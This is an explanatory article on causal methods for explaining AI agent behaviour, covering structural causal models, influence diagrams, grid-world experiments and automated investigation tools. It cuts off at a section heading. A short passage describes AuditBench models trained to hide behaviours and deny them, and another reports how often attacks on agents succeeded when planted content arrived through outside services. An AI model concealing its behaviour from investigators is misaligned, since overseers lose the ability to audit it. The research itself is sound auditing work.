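# Causal analysis of why AI agents act as they do

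## Causal models and influence diagrams

Causal analysis of AI agents is a family of methods for finding out why an artificial agent (a system that picks actions to pursue an objective) acts as it does. An analyst changes something the agent sees, remembers or could achieve, and uses the resulting change in behaviour to infer what the decision depended on. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in small mazes where the reward was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. The agent collected the reward almost every time. When they switched the reward to the other side without changing the floor, the agent still mostly chose a side based on the floor.

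Nobody could have discovered this by watching the agent in its original mazes, because "go to the reward" and "go left on sand" produce the same moves there. The two explanations predict different moves only in mazes that were not part of training. Researchers use structural causal models to state exactly what an experiment in such mazes adds to the observations. A related tool, the causal influence diagram, lets them work out what an agent with a given objective would do.

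### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a function for each one, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model does not explain. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write it as four parts: background variables U, the variables V that the model is about, a collection of functions F, and a probability distribution P(U). Each function has the form

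v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u for its background factors. The arrow is there instead of an equals sign because the relation runs one way: a change in a parent changes v, while forcing a new value on v does nothing to the parents. All the chance in the model sits in P(U). Once the background factors have their values, the functions settle everything else. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the model's causal graph, which in work on agents normally contains no loops.

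This example is similar to the content recommender in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) but simpler. A recommender shows each user one post, either calm or inflammatory. There are ten equally likely types of user. The calm post agitates types 1 and 2, and the inflammatory post agitates types 1 to 8. Expected clicks are 0.3, plus 0.3 if the user is agitated, plus 0.1 if the post is calm.

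The graph has four nodes: Post, User type, Agitation and Clicks. Arrows run from Post and User type to Agitation, from Agitation to Clicks, and directly from Post to Clicks. Agitation is therefore a mediator, a variable on a causal path between an input (the post) and an outcome (the clicks). The missing arrows are assumptions too. For instance, leaving out an arrow from User type to Clicks assumes that a user's type can affect clicks only through agitation.

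| User types | Agitated by calm post | Agitated by inflammatory post | Clicks, calm post | Clicks, inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | yes | yes | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3–8 | no | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 9–10 | no | no | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The model still needs a function for Post. For the moment, let a coin choose it.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside the model. It replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function as it was. X then no longer depends on its usual causes, but everything downstream of X still responds to it in the usual way. (A "soft" intervention puts in a different function instead of a constant.) In the example, under do(Post = inflammatory), eight users in ten become agitated, so expected clicks are 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54. Under do(Post = calm), two users in ten become agitated, so expected clicks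 are 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.46. The difference, 0.08, is the causal effect on clicks of showing the inflammatory post instead of the calm one.

### Three kinds of query

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual (*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, 2019).

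An association query, P(y | x), is about how likely Y is among cases where X holds. Sales records are enough to establish, for example, that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. An intervention query, P(y | do(x)), is about how likely Y would be if someone set X, such as what would happen to sales if a shop doubled its price. Past records of high prices are a poor guide to this, because whatever raised the price then may also have affected the customers. A counterfactual query is about how a particular case, whose outcome is already settled, would have turned out had something been different. Pearl's example is what Joe, who has two years of college and a known salary, would earn had he finished college.

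When a coin flip chooses the post, association and intervention give the same answers. The answers can differ when the choice of post depends on the user. Suppose the recommender can see each user's type, and shows the inflammatory post to types 3 to 8 and the calm post to everyone else. Every viewer of the inflammatory post ends up agitated, and so do half the viewers of the calm one (types 1 and 2, but not 9 and 10). Someone reading the recommender's logs would conclude that the inflammatory post raises the rate of agitation by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%. The true effect is 60 points, from 20% to 80%.

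User type is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even where neither affects the other. In the maze, a purer example, floor and reward position had no effect on each other and varied together only because the layouts paired them.

If the analyst has measured the confounder, there is a way to correct for it. Pearl illustrates it with a drug, where gender affects both who takes it and who recovers. Find the recovery rate for each combination of drug and gender, then average over the genders in their population proportions:

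P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This gives the right answer only if gender is the sole common cause, and Pearl points out that in this three-variable graph the data cannot test that assumption. The recommender's logs have a different problem, because each type of user received only one of the two posts. The logs therefore contain no rate of agitation for, say, type 5 users who saw the calm post, and the formula needs that rate to compute its average. Randomising the post solves both problems, because assigning it by coin toss removes the arrow from User type to Post.

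Counterfactuals need more than this. Take one user, of unknown type, who saw the inflammatory post and became agitated. Would the calm post have agitated this user too? Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out Pearl's procedure, which has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened ("abduction"). The user must belong to one of types 1 to 8, with probability 1/8 each.
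2. Change the variable in question ("action"). Set Post to calm.
3. Recompute everything downstream ("prediction"). Of the eight remaining types, only 1 and 2 would still become agitated.

The chance is 2/8, or 0.25, and the user's expected clicks under the calm post are 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.475. Both are slightly higher than for a user drawn at random (0.2 and 0.46), because this user's reaction to the inflammatory post is evidence about them.

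That answer depends heavily on the functions. If the calm post agitated types 9 and 10 instead of types 1 and 2, each post would still agitate the same share of users, and an experimenter who cannot see user types would get identical results from any trial of the two posts, however large. But the counterfactual answer would drop from 0.25 to zero, because no user agitated by the inflammatory post would be agitated by the calm one.

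Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the recommender is typical in this respect. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost all structural causal models (all but a set of measure zero), data from one level leave some questions at higher levels undetermined. Observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, and experiments alone do not determine counterfactuals. To answer these questions, the analyst has to add assumptions about the mechanism, usually as a graph.

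Some people conclude that the top level is not worth having, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about counterfactuals. This view is understandable when a figure like 0.25 rests on a detail that no trial could check, but counterfactuals are easier to check for software agents than for people. Pearl remarks that nobody can take patients who have had a drug and rerun them without it, whereas an analyst can do more or less that with an agent in a simulator. In Déletang and colleagues' set-up, the background factors amount to a random seed, so they can hold the seed fixed, rewind the episode, change one event and run it again.

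### Causal influence diagrams

A structural causal model needs a function for every variable, including the agent's choice. So far, a coin flip or a predefined rule has set the value of Post. To ask what an agent would choose given its goals, we have to leave the function for Post unspecified.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that can include such blanks. It has three types of node. Chance nodes, often drawn as circles, represent features of the environment. Decision nodes, often drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, often drawn as diamonds, represent the quantities whose expected total the agent tries to maximise. In the recommender's diagram, Post is the decision node, Clicks is the utility node, and User type and Agitation are chance nodes.

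Arrows into a decision node are information links. An arrow from X to the decision means that the agent knows the value of X when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system cannot measure activity. Its only information link comes from the step count on a fitness tracker, so it has to use step count as a proxy for activity.

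A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, possibly with some randomness. In the basic recommender example, no arrow enters Post, so the recommender observes nothing about the user and has only two deterministic policies, always calm and always inflammatory. If we add an information link from User type to Post, a deterministic policy becomes a list of ten choices, one per type, and there are 1,024 such policies. The best one chooses calm for types 1, 2, 9 and 10 and inflammatory for the rest, and it gets 0.58 clicks. This policy produced the misleading logs above.

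The diagram shows which variables depend directly on which and what the agent can see, but it contains no numbers. Adding functions and probabilities to it gives a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Everitt and colleagues, who introduced the term, define it as a tuple of a diagram G, background variables E, a set F containing a function for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution P over E. A policy π is the missing function for the decision. Adding it turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy is any π that gives the highest expected total utility.

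Their definitions cover a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task. In the basic recommender, the optimal policy is to show the inflammatory post, which scores 0.54 compared with 0.46 for the alternative. The objective counts only clicks, but this policy agitates eight users in ten, while the alternative would agitate two.

Causal models and influence diagrams have separate origins. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people and firms choose well under uncertainty. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates their invention to the mid-1970s and describes them as a replacement for awkward decision trees.

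Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes a modeling error that a graph would have made easy to see. A standard model of contract bidding, dating from 1956, implicitly assumed that a firm that knows its own bid learns nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. This assumption was false, and analysts found the mistake in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases.

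An arrow in those early diagrams could show just that one quantity was informative about another, without implying that it caused it. Pearl developed his causal models separately, from the 1990s on. In 2002 Dawid, the sceptic about counterfactuals, replaced the usual probability tables in an influence diagram with deterministic functions, an early sketch of what became the SCIM.

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues required every arrow to be causal, and the 2021 paper added the functions. Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to find out what a client should do. Everitt and colleagues "invert the perspective" and use the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do when its training rewards a given objective.

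Structural causal games model several agents at once. Hammond and colleagues built them on the multi-agent influence diagrams of Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and Pearl's account of causation, which seems generous because Hammond and colleagues place the older diagrams below the fully interventional level. Single-agent diagrams are still used. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

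### The trained agent and the optimal agent

A graph that includes an agent's choice can be either of two different things, which are easy to confuse.

Déletang and colleagues built a causal model of the maze agent's actual behavior. The model treats the choice of left or right as an ordinary variable, and they estimated its probabilities from a thousand runs without assuming that the choice was a good one. An influence diagram of the same maze would leave the choice unspecified and make the reward the utility, and the analyst would predict the choice by assuming that the agent does as well as it can. An optimal agent that sees the reward goes to it regardless of the floor, but the trained agent did not. Even if the diagram described the maze accurately, the prediction would fail, because the assumption of optimality does not hold outside the layouts on which the agent trained.

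In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues match causal graphs with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the physical stance, which predicts a system's behavior from its workings. They match influence diagrams with his intentional stance, which predicts behavior by supposing that the system has goals and pursues them sensibly.

Knowing that an agent is optimal may not be enough to tell why it acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that knows whether its user prefers comedy or drama and can show either of these, or something addictive. The user watches anything that fits the preference or is addictive. Always matching the preference and always showing addictive content therefore both score the maximum, so both policies are optimal. One would have to examine a real system to find out which of them it had learned.

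The distinction also affects what an intervention does. Hammond and colleagues separate interventions made after the agent has settled on its policy from those made before, when the agent can still adapt. Suppose the platform keeps every user calm whatever the post, written do(Agitation = no). A recommender that has already settled on the inflammatory post keeps showing it, and clicks fall from 0.54 to 0.3. A recommender that chooses its policy after the change switches to the calm post and gets 0.4. Experiments on a model that no longer learns and has no sign of the change measure the 0.3. Reasoning about optimal policies in the altered diagram gives the 0.4.

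Ward and colleagues note that a SCIM can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. An agent might choose the best action according to its model of the world and still choose badly because that model is wrong. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) therefore use separate structural causal models for the agent's internal model and the real environment, and treat any match between the two as an explicit assumption.

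The two methods also require different evidence. To fit a causal model to an agent's behaviour, an analyst needs a trained agent and enough control over its surroundings to run experiments, whereas drawing an influence diagram requires knowledge of the environment and the objective. Everitt and colleagues concede that this knowledge can be hard to obtain, but much of it follows from the designers' own choices, and the designers can draw the diagram before there is an agent to test.

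## Telling causes of behaviour from correlates

Fitting a causal model to a trained agent takes experiments. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a short manual on how to run them, with worked cases. It is more than five years old and its subjects are small neural networks that move around two-dimensional grids, so its numbers don't apply to current systems. Its experimental designs are still useful because the mazes are simple enough to show exactly why each experiment works, and researchers now use the same designs on language-model agents.

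### Rewinding and branching

An episode consists of four quantities at each time step t: the state of the world w, the observation o that the agent receives, the agent's memory m, and its action a. Each is a function of earlier quantities and a random seed ω:

w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω) and o_t = O(w_t, ω)

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω) and a_t = A(m_t, ω)

Because the random seed fixes everything else, the analyst can rewind to any step, change a state or an action, and attribute any difference in the new branch to that change.

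A full record of states is too detailed to reason about. So the analyst picks a few variables, such as the floor type and the end of the maze the agent reached, draws a causal graph over them, and estimates the probabilities from simulated runs. The estimates start from a flat prior, which treats every outcome as equally likely before any data come in. If a yes-or-no outcome occurs in k of n runs, its estimated probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

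That probably explains why the figure 0.996 appears so often below. The formula gives 0.996 for 250 runs out of 250 and 0.004 for none out of 250, so one can read these figures as "every time" and "never". Once the model is complete, the analyst uses it to answer causal questions and checks the answers in the simulator.

### Floor or reward

The sand-and-grass maze described earlier is T-shaped, with the reward at one end of the crossbar. The agent already described, agent A, trained on only two layouts. Déletang and colleagues also trained an agent B on all four combinations of floor and reward side. Both agents collect the reward almost every time in A's two layouts.

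The causal graph has four variables. C is the unobserved rule that generates the layouts, and arrows run from it to the reward's location R and the floor F. Arrows may also run from R and from F to T, the end that the agent reaches. To test whether R affects T, the experimenters sampled one of the two usual layouts, flipped a coin to decide whether to move the reward to the other end, and let the agent run. To test whether F affects T, they randomised the floor.

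The quantity of interest is the probability that the agent goes left when someone puts the reward on the left. Splitting it by floor gives

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | do(R = l), F = f) P(F = f | do(R = l))

Both factors on the right simplify. Moving the reward does not change the floor, because there is no arrow from R to F and the intervention cuts the arrow from C to R. The second factor is therefore just P(F = f). As for the first, C can influence the agent's choice only by way of the reward and the floor. Once both of those have definite values, it makes no difference whether the reward got there by hand or by the usual rule, so R = l can replace do(R = l). The result is the adjustment formula, which is the same one that Pearl applied to the drug and gender example:

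P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | R = l, F = f) P(F = f)

Ordinary conditioning differs from the adjustment formula only in how it weights each floor. The adjustment formula uses P(F = f), the floor's share among all mazes, while conditioning uses P(F = f | R = l), its share among mazes with the reward on the left. In A's training layouts, a reward on the left always comes with the same floor, so conditioning puts all the weight on that floor. For an agent that looks only at the floor, conditioning on a left reward gives a probability of 1 of going left, which looks like perfect pursuit of the reward, while adjusting gives about 0.5.

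Like the recommender's logs, the original layouts lack a number that the formula requires. The missing number is how often the agent goes left when the reward is on the left and the floor is the "wrong" one, and the coin flip lets us measure it.

| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, reward observed on left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, reward observed on right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
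| Goes left, reward put on left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, reward put on right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left, floor set to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right, floor set to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A goes left with probability 0.536 when the reward is on the left and 0.527 (1 − 0.473) when it is on the right, so moving the reward shifts that probability by about one percentage point. Changing the floor shifts it by 98 points. For agent B, moving the reward shifts the probability by 99 points, and changing the floor shifts it by about one.

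According to the write-up's text, A trained with sand on the left and grass on the right, but the results table shows A going left on grass. One of them has the labels swapped, but the conclusion is the same either way because it depends only on A following the floor.

Moving the reward was enough to show that the reward did not drive agent A's behaviour. The experimenters still had to find out what did, and in this case they could do so by looking at the maze.

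### Memory inside and outside the agent

When an agent solves a task that seems to require memory, observers may conclude that it remembers. In the second experiment, a grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which end of the maze holds the reward. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn.

Agent a has a memory layer and agent b has none. Both nearly always reach the correct end (agent a 0.996 with either cue, agent b 0.990 and 0.977), and both have usually moved to the correct side of the corridor by the halfway point.

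Déletang and colleagues suspected that an agent could do this without remembering anything, by walking to the wall on the correct side and then following it. To check, they let the agent see the cue, waited three steps, and pushed the agent across to the opposite wall.

Agent a went back and collected the reward with probability 0.996 in both directions. Agent b succeeded with probability 0.107 when the correct end was on the left, and 0.004 when it was on the right. Agent b usually failed because it has no memory. Its action depends only on what it can see, and at the right-hand wall it sees the same thing whether it walked there or someone pushed it.

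In the causal graph, the cue can affect the final choice directly or through the agent's position. Forcing the position while leaving the cue unchanged shows whether the cue has a direct effect. The team's key-door experiment extends this method to measure how much of an effect travels along a chosen route. An engineer could have seen from agent b's code that it had no memory layer. But pushing agent a showed that it used its memory layer for this task, which the layer's presence alone would not have shown.

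### An average that hides the failures

In the third experiment, an agent has to collect a reward in a square room. Agent A trained with rewards anywhere in the room, and agent B only with rewards in the southern quadrant. When the reward was also in the south during testing, both agents looked competent, with success rates of 0.988 for A and 0.965 for B. The experimenters then moved the reward around.

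| Reward moved to | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

This is arguably just testing on new cases with causal notation added, since nothing confounds the reward's location and there is nothing to adjust for. But the experiment does add the habit of setting the suspect variable to each of its values in turn and reporting the results separately. Agent B succeeds about 61% of the time averaged over the four quadrants, and no one would know from that average alone to keep it away from the north of the room.

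Déletang and colleagues remark that B's performance falls as the reward gets further from the south. That fits the result for the north, but east and west are presumably equally far from the south, and B's performance differs by 20 points between them, so something else about the room or the training must matter too. The researchers suggest dividing the room more finely as a next step.

### Leader and imitator

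In the experiments so far, the analyst knew which way any influence could run, because an agent cannot influence the floor. In the fourth experiment, the analyst does not know which of two agents influences the other. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, picks a direction at random, and the other, the imitator, copies the leader with occasional errors.

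Recordings cannot settle which is which. The probability of any pair of moves factorises equally well in two ways,

P(B, R) = P(B) P(R | B) = P(R) P(B | R)

Blue leads in the first reading and red leads in the second. Timing can't tell the readings apart either, because blue and red move together. An analyst who starts out thinking the two readings are equally likely will still think so after any number of recordings.

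Now force the red agent to step left, and watch blue. If blue is the leader, it takes no notice and steps left with probability 0.5. If red is the leader, blue copies it and steps left with probability 0.9, assuming that the imitator fails to match 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that blue is the leader:

- if blue steps left: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25/0.70 ≈ 0.36
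- if blue steps right: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83

Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823, using likelihoods estimated from a thousand simulated runs. They describe the imitator as "sampling a random action 10% of the time", which is slightly ambiguous because a random action can match the leader's. If half of them did, the mismatch rate would be 5% and the answers would be 0.345 and 0.909, but the published figures fit a 10% mismatch rate.

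The tie breaks because the probability of red's step drops out of the calculation. Under do(R = l), the analyst chooses red's step, so only blue's response carries information about who leads.

A single push is weak evidence, especially when blue follows, but the evidence from repeated pushes adds up. Each time blue follows, the odds that red is the leader rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so five in a row bring the probability that red is the leader to about 95%. Each failure to follow multiplies the odds that blue is the leader by five.

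### Limits of the method

All of these experiments began with a good guess about what might affect the agent's behaviour, such as the floor, the wall or the southern quadrant. Déletang and colleagues call this the main difficulty, because the hypotheses and experiments depend on human ingenuity, the work is laborious, and a confounder that is obvious in a toy maze may be hard to spot elsewhere. They thought the method would apply to language models such as GPT-3, but expected choosing hypotheses and interventions to be harder there.

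They also give only the number of runs, without confidence intervals. This hardly matters for the large contrasts. If the thousand runs in the square room split evenly between the quadrants, the 0.230 for the north has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The omission matters more for the good results, because an agent that succeeds in all of 250 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is a lot for a system that acts thousands of times a day. The authors warn that small samples can lead an analyst to underestimate the chance of failure.

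They also saw no clear way to scale the process up, by automation or otherwise. This was the obvious obstacle in 2021, but it is less of one now because language models can propose a hypothesis, edit a prompt and run the experiment themselves.

### Automating the experiments

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the first step to automate is choosing the variables. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a trained agent's actions, record the resulting total reward, and fit a small causal model that responds to interventions much as the full system does. They prove that, for a certain class of models, exactly one such reduction matches the full system perfectly. The method found biases and failure modes when tested on a pendulum and a table-tennis robot.

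However, it intervenes on the actions and measures their effect on the reward. It can therefore explain why a policy does well or badly, but not whether agent A relies on the floor, which is a question about what comes before the action. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs that also predict the agent's behaviour in four standard test environments, and reports that graphs with hundreds of variables are still hard to learn and display.

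Language-model agents do not come with a list of variables, and a person or another model usually reads the transcript and names the cause of a failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how this can mislead. In 84.9% of 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent succeeded, the malicious content arrived in the response of an outside service. This high share is not evidence that the route makes attacks succeed, because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that the route matters in either direction.

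*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, the most complete automated version of the manual's workflow. An investigator model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags something odd. It settles on a yes-or-no question that measures the oddity, then edits the prompt, collects new responses and checks whether the rate of "yes" answers changes. A thorough investigation runs 10 to 15 of these experiments and costs about $1.90 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

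Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. It claimed that the function's output stopped near "max", when it actually went up to max + min − 1. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b and left the arithmetic alone, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The parameter names influenced the model's answers, as the floor influenced agent A's behaviour.

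Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than the investigator's explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. But about a tenth of the claims drawn from the edits failed when an agent re-ran the edit, and about another tenth were dropped because the edit had changed more than one thing. The system also skips behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses. Only about 9% of the prompts in its main pool came from agent-style transcripts with tools or system instructions, and the rest were ordinary chats.

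The same team tested whether reading the model's internal activations could replace the experiments. They gave a predictor the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of three interpretability tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions included the causal link from feature to behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Reading activations without changing anything is still observation, so this result is perhaps unsurprising.

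Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good hypotheses about the cause of a behaviour are easy to generate, and that telling the right one from its rivals is the harder skill. They took four puzzling behaviours whose causes other researchers had published, described each to two older models without giving the cause, and asked them to guess it. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

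I would not rely on this too heavily, because people who knew the answers wrote the four descriptions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a less guided task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it, and had an investigator agent submit ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. In some investigations, the agent had relevant evidence but did not form a hypothesis from it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might well do better. Still, explaining a behaviour that someone has already pointed out is easier than noticing it.

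**Designing the experiment.** A model that has a hypothesis may still test it badly. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on artificial systems of equations whose variables have meaningless names. The model must find which variables directly affect an outcome, and each observation or experiment uses part of a fixed budget. The crucial step is a controlled comparison, which changes one candidate variable while holding the others fixed. Without it, a variable that affects the outcome only through another variable looks like a direct cause.

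Across 6,727 attempts by 13 models, the great majority of errors came from how the models designed their experiments. In the linear systems, 94.4% of the errors that the benchmark could trace arose before the model had made any comparison that could give the answer. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When they gave it results from experiments that left the other variables free, it did so in 9. It evidently did not notice the lack of control in the second set, or could not correct for it.

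A spending budget 125 times larger raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%, but the model tested more candidates and still hardly ever ran a controlled comparison. Three models that had never run controlled comparisons unprompted did so when given a written five-step procedure, and they then reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra, which ran them without being told to, got every system right. So the strongest models have this skill, but it is far from general. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI research systems, which often cannot identify a design that would separate a hypothesis from its rivals until someone has supplied much of that design.

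These systems of equations are not agents, and they contain no hidden variables. Someone investigating a real agent must also decide what the candidate causes are.

To test what caused a single reply, it is enough to edit the prompt and generate new responses. Testing an agent that has taken fifty steps requires a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier step. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of language-model agents that search the web and solve mathematics problems. The system reads the log of a failed task, proposes which step was at fault, restores the saved state at that step, edits the plan or the instruction, and lets the agents continue. It tests each hypothesis three times.

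A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly carry out the edit but make no progress. Over the three sets of web and general-assistant tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 234 hypotheses, of which 49 were validated, 16 partially validated, 46 refuted and 123 inconclusive. In most of the inconclusive cases, the agents could not or did not follow the edit. One edit, for instance, was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent had no tool for doing so. It scrolled down one page and stopped.

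Some of the refuted hypotheses were poor to begin with. One was that the browsing agent failed a task because it could not find a file, when it had already opened that file. In the experiment, the agent was told to open the file again, and it still failed the task. GPT-4o proposed the hypotheses, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

"Validated" is also too strong a word for what the test shows. A better instruction may rescue a task whatever went wrong earlier, and Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same failure. They also compare the edited runs with the original failure, although a language-model agent that failed once might succeed by chance on a second try with no edit. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for chance by adding a placebo. It restores the same step, replays the agent's original action, lets the agent continue afresh, and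 subtracts the success rate of these runs from the rate with the edit.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts confidence intervals on every effect, which the grid-world study lacked, and identifies an error specific to agents that act partly at random. If the analyst redraws the agent's choice at an early, irrelevant step and lets the run continue, every later choice is redrawn too, including the one that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the last step at which redrawing the choice still makes a clear difference. He has tested this method on artificial models with known answers, but not yet on real agents' failures.

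All of this depends on the rewinding being exact, and for language-model agents it often is not. As Shah notes, models that run on a provider's shared servers can give different outputs for the same input even on their least random setting. (A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed does repeat itself.)

The environment can also make a restored run differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-task states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so that only the environment could vary. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the originals, but they then behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, which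 is part of what Déletang and colleagues wrote as ω. Restoring that position removed every mismatch.

The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, and the final result was the same every time, so neither comparing copies nor checking the result would have exposed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such mismatches change what a language model does next.

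## Which pathway an input acts through

The inflammatory post gets the basic recommender 0.08 more expected clicks than the calm one. It agitates users, who then click more, but it lacks the extra 0.1 clicks that the calm post brings. Comparing the posts gives only the net of these two larger effects, so a platform that wants to know how much it profits from agitation needs each effect separately.

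Courts had to distinguish between pathways before AI researchers did. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) discusses hiring disputes. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which affect who gets the job, but the legal question is only whether sex influences the decision directly. Fairness researchers later built tests of individual pathways for algorithms, including those of Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) and Nabi and Shpitser (2018). Déletang and colleagues credit Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) for the idea behind their own pathway experiment.

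In a typical case from Everitt and colleagues' paper, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, so it also affects the prediction. A pathway test can measure how much race influences the prediction through the school, but whether that influence is unfair is a moral and legal question.

### Direct and indirect effects

Write Y(x) for the value that an outcome takes under do(X = x), and M(x) for the value that a mediator takes. A nested counterfactual, Y(x, M(x′)), combines two interventions. It is the outcome if X were x while the mediator had the value it would have had under x′. With x* as the reference value of X, Pearl's definitions are:

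- total effect: E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]
- controlled direct effect, with the mediator fixed at m: E[Y(x, m)] − E[Y(x*, m)]
- natural direct effect: E[Y(x, M(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]
- natural indirect effect: E[Y(x*, M(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

For the recommender, x* is the calm post, x is the inflammatory post and the mediator is agitation.

| Post | Agitation as it would be under | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| calm | calm post | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.46 |
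| inflammatory | calm post | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| calm | inflammatory post | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.64 |
| inflammatory | inflammatory post | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54 |

The natural direct effect is 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10, and the natural indirect effect is 0.64 − 0.46 = +0.18. Together they make the total of +0.08. If the inflammatory post agitated no more users than the calm one does, it would lose the platform clicks, so its whole advantage comes through agitation. (Some proposed training objectives try to exclude a pathway of this kind.)

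The controlled and natural direct effects are both −0.10 here, but they can differ. Pearl imagines a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and who takes aspirin only to treat the headaches the drug causes. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. Its controlled direct effect is positive if a doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not the patient takes the drug. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin wants the controlled effect, while a manufacturer that plans to remove the headaches wants the natural one.

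There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one, but no variable can be held constant to block only the direct path.

Path-specific effects extend the idea to graphs with several mediators. The analyst chooses a set of arrows along which the change may travel. Every other arrow carries the value it would have carried under x*. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X in this modified model. In the recommender, if the change may travel from Post to Agitation to Clicks but not directly from Post to Clicks, the path-specific effect equals the natural indirect effect.

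### The key and the door

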